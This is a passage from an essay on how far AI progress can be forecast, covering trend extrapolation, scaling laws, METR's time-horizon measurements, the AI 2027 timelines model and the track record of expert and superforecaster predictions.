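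Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had defended such numbers a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that a probability is often just a more exact way of saying "fairly unlikely", and that people with a good record on many different questions deserve some trust on the next one, even if it has no precedent. Insurers use judgement too, because they have to decide whether to group a driver with everyone of her age, everyone in her town or everyone with her make of car, and each group gives a different frequency.

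These replies show that a credence can be meaningful without a reference class, but not that anyone's credence in AI extinction is accurate. A good record on questions that close within a year is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a century ahead, and experience of elections and wars may not carry over to machines that nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that the numbers are too unreliable to count for much by themselves. But their objection is about the evidence, so more evidence could answer it, whereas Deutsch thinks there is nothing to estimate.

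### Room for ideas nobody has had

Deutsch's best point against probabilities was that nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Zender's example is that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet at all, so they did not consider it unlikely. Bayesians, who treat all uncertainty as degrees of belief, answer that the list can end with "something else". Another reader of Deutsch's talk remarked that a forecaster can give some probability to a scientific insight that makes the question irrelevant.

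The philosopher Abner Shimony called this last item the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It completes the list, but nobody can say how probable it makes the evidence, which Bayes' theorem requires for every hypothesis. Scientists can work out what Newton's theory implies about the orbit of Mercury, but not what "some theory nobody has thought of" implies. They can still work out how far the evidence favours one known theory over another, because that comparison doesn't involve the catch-all, but they cannot work out how probable either theory is overall.

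Scientists also have reason to take the catch-all seriously. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories their predecessors had not thought of, even though those theories fitted the earlier evidence just as well as the ones believed at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists comparing every available theory of gravity would not have considered Einstein's.

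In *New theory about old evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out how a Bayesian might adjust when somebody thinks of a new theory. The new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old theories stay in the same proportions. If the catch-all has 20 per cent and the new theory gets 5, the catch-all drops to 15. Economists who study unawareness, the condition of not having thought of a possibility, have proposed similar rules. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that the old proportions should sometimes change. For example, a detective investigating a poisoning may suspect the butler and the gardener equally until it occurs to her that the poison could have come from a garden plant, which gives her a reason to suspect the gardener more.

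None of this tells a forecaster how dangerous the unknown possibilities are, but she doesn't have to pretend to know. Suppose she thinks that the scenarios people have described so far have an 80 per cent chance of including what will actually happen with AI, and that the risk of catastrophe within them is 5 per cent. The catch-all gets the other 20 per cent, with an unknown risk *r*. The total risk is

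0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × r = 0.04 + 0.20r.

Since *r* is between 0 and 1, the total is between 4 and 24 per cent. If she reports a single figure of 5 per cent, she is assuming that the things nobody has thought of are exactly as dangerous as the things people have thought of.

The range depends on the 20 per cent, which is itself a judgement. She can check it roughly against how often past forecasters left the actual outcome off their lists, and she should make it larger for distant dates. With 60 per cent in the catch-all and the same 5 per cent risk elsewhere, the total could be anything from 2 to 62 per cent. With 95 per cent in the catch-all, it could be almost anything. So Deutsch is nearly right about the distant future, where an honest range may be too wide to be useful. Over the next few years, most of what happens will probably come from ideas people already have, so the range can be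 narrow enough to be informative.

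## Can AI capabilities be forecast by extending trends?

Forecasters of AI often start from a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the length of the programming tasks a model can finish, and assume it will keep growing at the same rate. Masrani objects in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* that, unlike laws, "trends stop". If a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, nobody should expect the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

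The history of computer chips supports his point. For about three decades, processor clock speeds rose along with transistor counts. Around 2004, clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips overheated, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. Somebody who extended both curves in 2000 would have been right about transistor counts and badly wrong about clock speeds, and could not have known from the curves alone which trend would continue.

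But people rarely need a trend to last forever. A company designing a phone to sell in three years needs chips to keep improving only until then. It needs to know how often such trends break within three years and how large the errors are when they do, and anyone can check both in the historical record.

### Why a total can be regular

Improvements can add up to a steady trend even if each one depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Suppose an industry has a hundred teams, each with an even chance of cutting the cost of a product by 1 per cent this year. Nobody knows which teams will succeed, or how, but there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 40 and 60 of them will, which would cut the cost by between 33 and 45 per cent. If the industry had only one team, with an even chance of cutting the cost by 40 per cent, a forecaster could say only that the cost would either fall by 40 per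 cent or stay the same.

The calculation assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. If they all work with the same material and it reaches a physical limit, they will fail together. They also need continued funding. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the steady doubling required a rapidly growing effort. Chip makers also published shared roadmaps for many years and planned their research to meet them, so the forecast helped to make itself true.

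Popper said a trend depends on conditions like these. A forecaster who can name them, and has reason to think they will last a few more years, is not treating the trend as a law.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, grant that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron", and then measure how well it works. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

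y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with variance σ². The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost leaves it higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

A forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate μ and extends the line τ years ahead. The forecast will be off because new shocks pile up along the way, and also because the estimate of μ is slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The variance of the forecast error is roughly

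σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With six past changes, the bracket comes to 2 + 4/6 ≈ 2.67 for a forecast two years ahead and 10 + 100/6 ≈ 26.7 for one ten years ahead. The variance of the ten-year forecast is therefore ten times as large, and its typical error, the square root of the variance, is about 3.2 times as large. Uncertainty grows faster than it would from the shocks alone, but it grows at a known rate, and forecasting does not suddenly become impossible at some date.

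Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer, polystyrene and DNA sequencing. For each past year, they used only the latest six years of costs available at the time to forecast up to twenty years ahead. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simple version, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. The formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. The measured errors include cases where trends broke.

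Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels in 2030. The price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year up to 2013. If that trend continued, the natural logarithm of the price would fall by 1.7 by 2030, leaving panels at about 18 per cent of their 2013 price. The corrected formula gives the change in the logarithm a standard deviation of about 1, so Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. Deutsch's rule forbids probabilities of this kind, since the price depends on inventions nobody had made in 2013. But this probability is based on the record of thousands of earlier forecasts, so it is better supported than most.

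A weakness of the test is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They judged this from the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their data also cover only costs. Someone who had perfectly forecast the price of a transistor in 1970 would still not have known that people would use transistors to build social networks.

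Past data may also not show what is driving a trend. Under Wright's law, costs fall as companies gain experience of making a product. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on total production with forecasts based on the passage of time, and finds that they usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, as expected if production grows steadily. The two methods will disagree when production stops growing, because a forecast based only on time does not account for that change.

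### Scaling laws

Engineers who train language models rely on a regularity that does not involve the calendar at all. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large amount of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

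L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about seven equally likely options, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing from about six.

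Formulas like this have yielded good predictions. OpenAI's researchers predicted the final loss of GPT-4 (released in 2023) from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Loss is easy to predict because it is averaged over billions of tokens, so unusual successes and failures cancel out, much as they do among the hundred teams.

Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step the completion rate is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden leap to anyone who grades only the finished task. A forecaster who knew the steps could foresee the leap, but for most interesting abilities nobody knows what the steps are or how success at them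 depends on loss. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on another test, which required judging a bet by its odds rather than its result, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 broke the trend by getting nearly everything right.

Scaling laws are closer to what Popper called technological predictions than to prophecies, because engineers can use them to predict what they will get if they build a certain kind of model. They are not laws in his sense, since they hold only for particular designs and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula which implied that companies should spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Hoffmann's team later found that companies should increase training data as fast as model size, and their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size trained with the same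 amount of computing. This discovery changed the relation between computing and results that forecasters had been extending.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability more directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) it introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where the length of a task is the time it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the form

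P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and *h* is its 50 per cent horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster. It also averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

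From 2019 to early 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (METR 2026). Progress since 2024 has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, its successor two years later would have a horizon of about 170 hours (a month of someone's working time) at the slower rate and about 1,000 hours (six months) at the faster rate.

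A forecaster cannot decide which rate to use from statistics alone. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, the forecaster should use all the data if the underlying rate of progress is constant, and only the recent data if it has changed. To decide whether it has changed, the forecaster has to know something about how people build AI models.

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because growth has not slowed yet. As METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a statistical version of Masrani's objection, since the trend may have a ceiling and the data so far contain almost no information about where it is.

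Measurement has also become a problem. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the January version, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. This is reassuring for forecasters, because if horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times in the level shifts a predicted date by only about five months.

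A deeper doubt is whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart may partly reflect how its tasks happen to be spaced.

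*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason for this difference is that companies now train models by rewarding them for correct answers (reinforcement learning), which is much easier when somebody can check the answers quickly.

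Horizons also look much shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the best models would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks at an 80 per cent success rate, 133 times the roughly twelve minutes that OpenAI's internal data imply. Part of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do and hand over harder work as the models improve, so the internal figures probably understate progress. Even so, the gap is too large for anyone to predict the date of automated research directly from METR's chart.

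### The price of a given score

The research group Epoch AI has measured a trend that is easier to interpret. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about a thirteenfold fall in a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this rate at four times that of DNA sequencing and eighteen times that of lithium batteries. In their example, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than eighteen months later, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in eighteen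 months, so individual cases can differ greatly from the trend.

Farmer and Lafond would have expected this, because the faster a technology improves, the more its progress varies from year to year. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data, getting about 2.3 times cheaper in an average year, and a typical year's deviation from that average was large enough to cancel the year's progress or double it. Three years of data on something that improves even faster do not support a precise forecast for 2035.

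They do support a more modest forecast. Once a model can do something at great expense, somebody will probably do it cheaply soon afterwards, because companies can copy the method, train smaller models on the larger one's answers and remove waste. This needs new ideas, but mostly small ones of familiar kinds. Epoch's trend does not predict when a model will first do something that none can yet do at any price, and most of the disputed forecasts are about such firsts.

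### How much of the progress needs new ideas?

Popper's argument applies to ideas and not to the purchase of more chips, so it helps to separate the two. Epoch has estimated that the computing behind the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. Its researchers also estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given loss about threefold a year. If we take 4.5 for computing, the two together are worth

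4.5 × 3 = 13.5

times as much computing every year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, a little under three-fifths of this comes from computing and the rest from algorithms.

Computing is the easier part to forecast over a few years, since companies announce data centres long before opening them. Over longer periods, rising costs make the trend harder to extend. Epoch found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a run costs $100 million today and that growth continues, a run in ten years will cost about $630 billion, roughly what Sweden produces in a year. Investors may fund several more years of this growth, but they are unlikely to fund another ten unless the models earn enormous sums in the meantime.

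Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that the threefold yearly gain from algorithms came largely from one design, the transformer, rather than from many small improvements. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and added what others had reported, but could explain less than a hundredfold. Most of the remainder came from the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its advantage over the previous design grows with the amount of computing, so it helped large models a great deal but small ones only a little.

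This is a problem for anyone who defends AI forecasts by pointing to the hundred teams. A forecaster in 2016 could not have described the transformer, yet much of the progress he was trying to predict depended on it. Without it, another design might have worked nearly as well, or progress might have slowed drastically, and there is no way to check. The trend was smooth because companies increased their computing steadily, which spread the benefit of one large idea over several years. The same could happen again, but a smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that progress does not depend on rare ideas.

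Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may be a more recent case. The technique is decades old, but companies began applying it to language models on a large scale only around 2024, when METR's horizons started to grow faster. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, the faster rate may last only until companies have used up the easy gains.

### When AI does the research

A trend also changes when the people behind it change how they work. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

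In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detail. In October the company's agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks of two to four hours that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. The results depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

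This unevenness limits how much automation can speed up research as a whole. Suppose that agents do half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and the other half no faster. The work then takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents did the first half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

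The best evidence about the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

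Whether the pace keeps rising depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into stages in *Updates from METR report*: better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. Davidson thinks the doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments already holds research back severely, but he thinks it may do so later. He also thinks progress may slow if the best new algorithms, like the transformer, show their advantages only at a larger scale than companies can afford.

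Automated research changes the conditions behind the trend, which undermines simple extrapolation. A forecaster who extends the old rate assumes that automation makes no difference. Extending the new rate instead means assuming that people will not run short of computing or good ideas, and neither assumption follows from the curve.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The AI Futures Project built acceleration into its forecast from the start. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's measure the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To support the *AI 2027* scenario, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic modelled when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do the programming work of a leading company's researchers thirty times as fast and as cheaply. One of their two methods extended METR's horizons at 80 per cent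 success from 15 minutes, when the simulation starts in 2025, to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put that horizon at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

The model gave roughly equal weight to two growth curves. On one, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. On the other, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the second took about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The model then shortened the projected time further to allow for AI speeding up research.

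A computational physicist who went through the code published a long critique, mostly about the second curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then infinitely many doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T/a.

With *T* = 4.5 and *a* = 0.1, this comes to 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and the formula gives meaningless values for any later date.

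| Months from the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling is 10 per cent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The starting point hardly matters on such a curve. A model that could manage only tasks of a nanosecond in 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon 45 months later. Lifland's threshold of ten years of work is about eighty times Jurkovic's of a month and a half, yet the curve passes it less than eight months later. With steady doubling the gap would be more than two years. The forecast date therefore depended little on METR's measurements of how good the models were, or on the forecasters' judgement of how good they needed to be. It depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent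 less time than the last. At 5 per cent the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15 per cent after 30. Yet in the original model Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the figure at 10 per cent in every simulation.

A year of new data could not have shown which rate of speed-up was right. The first three doublings take 12.2 months in total if each is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, 12.8 months if each is 5 per cent shorter, and 13.5 months if the doubling time stays constant. These totals differ by a few weeks, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

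Lifland accepted some of the critic's points, withdrew one argument for the curve and released a revised model in June 2025 that allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent. He still disagreed with the critic about the method as a whole. The forecasters argued that an AI able to do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so horizons must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. They also thought that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks.

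The argument about infinite horizons is sound if people eventually build such an AI. But the acceleration could begin in 2026 or 2060, so the argument cannot support a date. The argument about skills could support one if somebody measured how much harder longer tasks are for models, but Fithian's results for shorter tasks are evidence against that argument. METR's finding at Anthropic is better evidence for some acceleration than anything Lifland and Jurkovic had in 2025. It still does not establish their curve, because research that doubles in speed and then stays at that speed produces a steeper exponential, which never reaches an infinite horizon.

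## How well have forecasts of AI done?

If nobody could forecast AI by rational methods, people who study it closely would do no better than people who guess. A guesser can answer 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question, and can predict that next year's score on a test will match this year's. A forecaster who regularly beats both guesses knows something about the future, even if she does not know what anyone will discover.

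EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were consistently biased on some important subjects. AI has been harder to forecast than most subjects. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Earlier analyses had found these forecasts significantly better than chance, but worse than the site's average.

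The earliest forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, an even larger error. He had a few promising programs as evidence, but no measurements of how fast programs were improving. Forecasters in the 2020s have had such measurements, and most of their errors have been underestimates of progress.

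### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four forecasting questions. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would have on a given test in June of each of the next four years. MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, caused the most surprise. The best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities.

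The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022. The forecast for that month was 38 points too low, and a guess of no change would have been 43 points too low. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a test of exam questions in many subjects and on a test of video recognition. They overestimated progress only on a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the model.

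Popper's argument explains part of the miss on MATH. Minerva wrote out its working before giving an answer. Google researchers showed how much this helps in a January 2022 paper, months after the forecasts, so nobody could have included that result in a 2021 forecast. But the forecasters could have allowed for the chance that somebody would find a new technique, and they gave that chance too little weight.

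They and others did better after they had seen the error. Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had also underestimated progress, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. His forecasts were well calibrated, and the Metaculus crowd's were slightly better.

The largest test of this kind began in the same summer, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments on world events. They made forecasts, argued with one another and revised them. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about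 equally accurate overall.

On AI both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
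| Score reached on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened before and to distrust dramatic stories. This works well for elections and coups, which happen at a fairly steady rate, but badly for a quantity growing exponentially, because its past growth always looks slow.

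In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, against 3 per cent for the AI experts. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how much long-range risk they saw, so the superforecasters' short-range errors don't show that they also underestimated the long-range risk. Someone can expect machines to improve quickly and also expect people to keep them under control.

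### The Olympiad

The Olympiad also settled a disagreement between two people who had thought about AI for years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

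In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own system, 35 points out of 42. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

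Even this careful bet left room for argument about the deadline. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which is an easier deadline to meet than the contest in July. Christiano said in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted to settle the question by the stricter wording.

Christiano's forecast of 8 per cent earned a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16 per cent earned 0.71, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One event is weak evidence, and it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of only two. But informed people have repeatedly given low probabilities to AI results that then happened. Popper's argument would lead us to expect errors in random directions, from which nobody could learn much. Forecasters can correct errors that keep going the same way, as Steinhardt's second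 attempt shows.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the beginning of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually not much, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

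| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
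| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the forecasters were off by 10 points on average, while a guess of no change would have been off by 30. They did not know how companies would improve their models, but they hardly needed that knowledge to answer these questions.

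The forecasters' largest miss on a test was on Cybench, partly because they didn't use the trend. Some who explained their answers said only that the tasks seemed hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of appearing to have built a hacking tool.

The forecasters did worse at predicting revenue. Many multiplied the starting figure by two or three because revenue had been growing at about that rate. Their starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, gives only about $19 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. Extrapolation failed here, as did every other method, even though the forecasters who used it were more excited about AI than almost anyone.

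Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected them later. A year of accurate test-score predictions is therefore little evidence for whose AGI date to believe.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the first of her surveys of AI researchers, in which 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Scott Alexander checked their answers about seven years later in his Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged them, taken together, "just right".

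The individual forecasts were much less accurate. The researchers had thought AI would need about three years to beat people at the video game Angry Birds and about ten to write a good high-school essay. By 2023 it could write the essay but still could not win the game. The researchers were right on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and that average would have been little help to a company deciding which jobs to automate.

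Grace's second survey, in the middle of 2022, was less accurate. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and soon ChatGPT and GPT-4 did several things that the researchers surveyed had expected to take years, including writing the essay.

The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers was the largest yet, and its results are a good reason to distrust distant dates. The researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. People whose answers vary this much with the wording of a question or a year of news do not have much evidence about the date.

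### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI every month. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public. These groups expected much less progress by 2030 than the heads of the AI companies were predicting.

The panel's short-range forecasts that can now be checked have mostly been wrong. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). He recalls predicting that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most panellists gave. AI had scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected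 OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

The panel's answers about METR's time horizon show where some of these errors came from. In April 2026 the longest task that a model could finish 80 per cent of the time was one that takes people an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. Before the survey had even closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had before 2024, it would grow in a little over eight months to

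1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

At the faster rate since then, a doubling every four months, the figure would be 6.4 hours. The experts' median answer matched the out-of-date trend, whether or not they used it.

The panel still expects AGI to be a long way off. The median expert thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and that if they do, it will probably be around 2050. Superforecasters say 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the next wave, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance.

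Some of the panel's longer-range numbers are easy to mistake for probabilities of the events they describe. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. Someone might answer 23 per cent because he is sure that a minority will say so whatever happens. The institute corrected the report after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the mistake, according to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

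### Grading *AI 2027*

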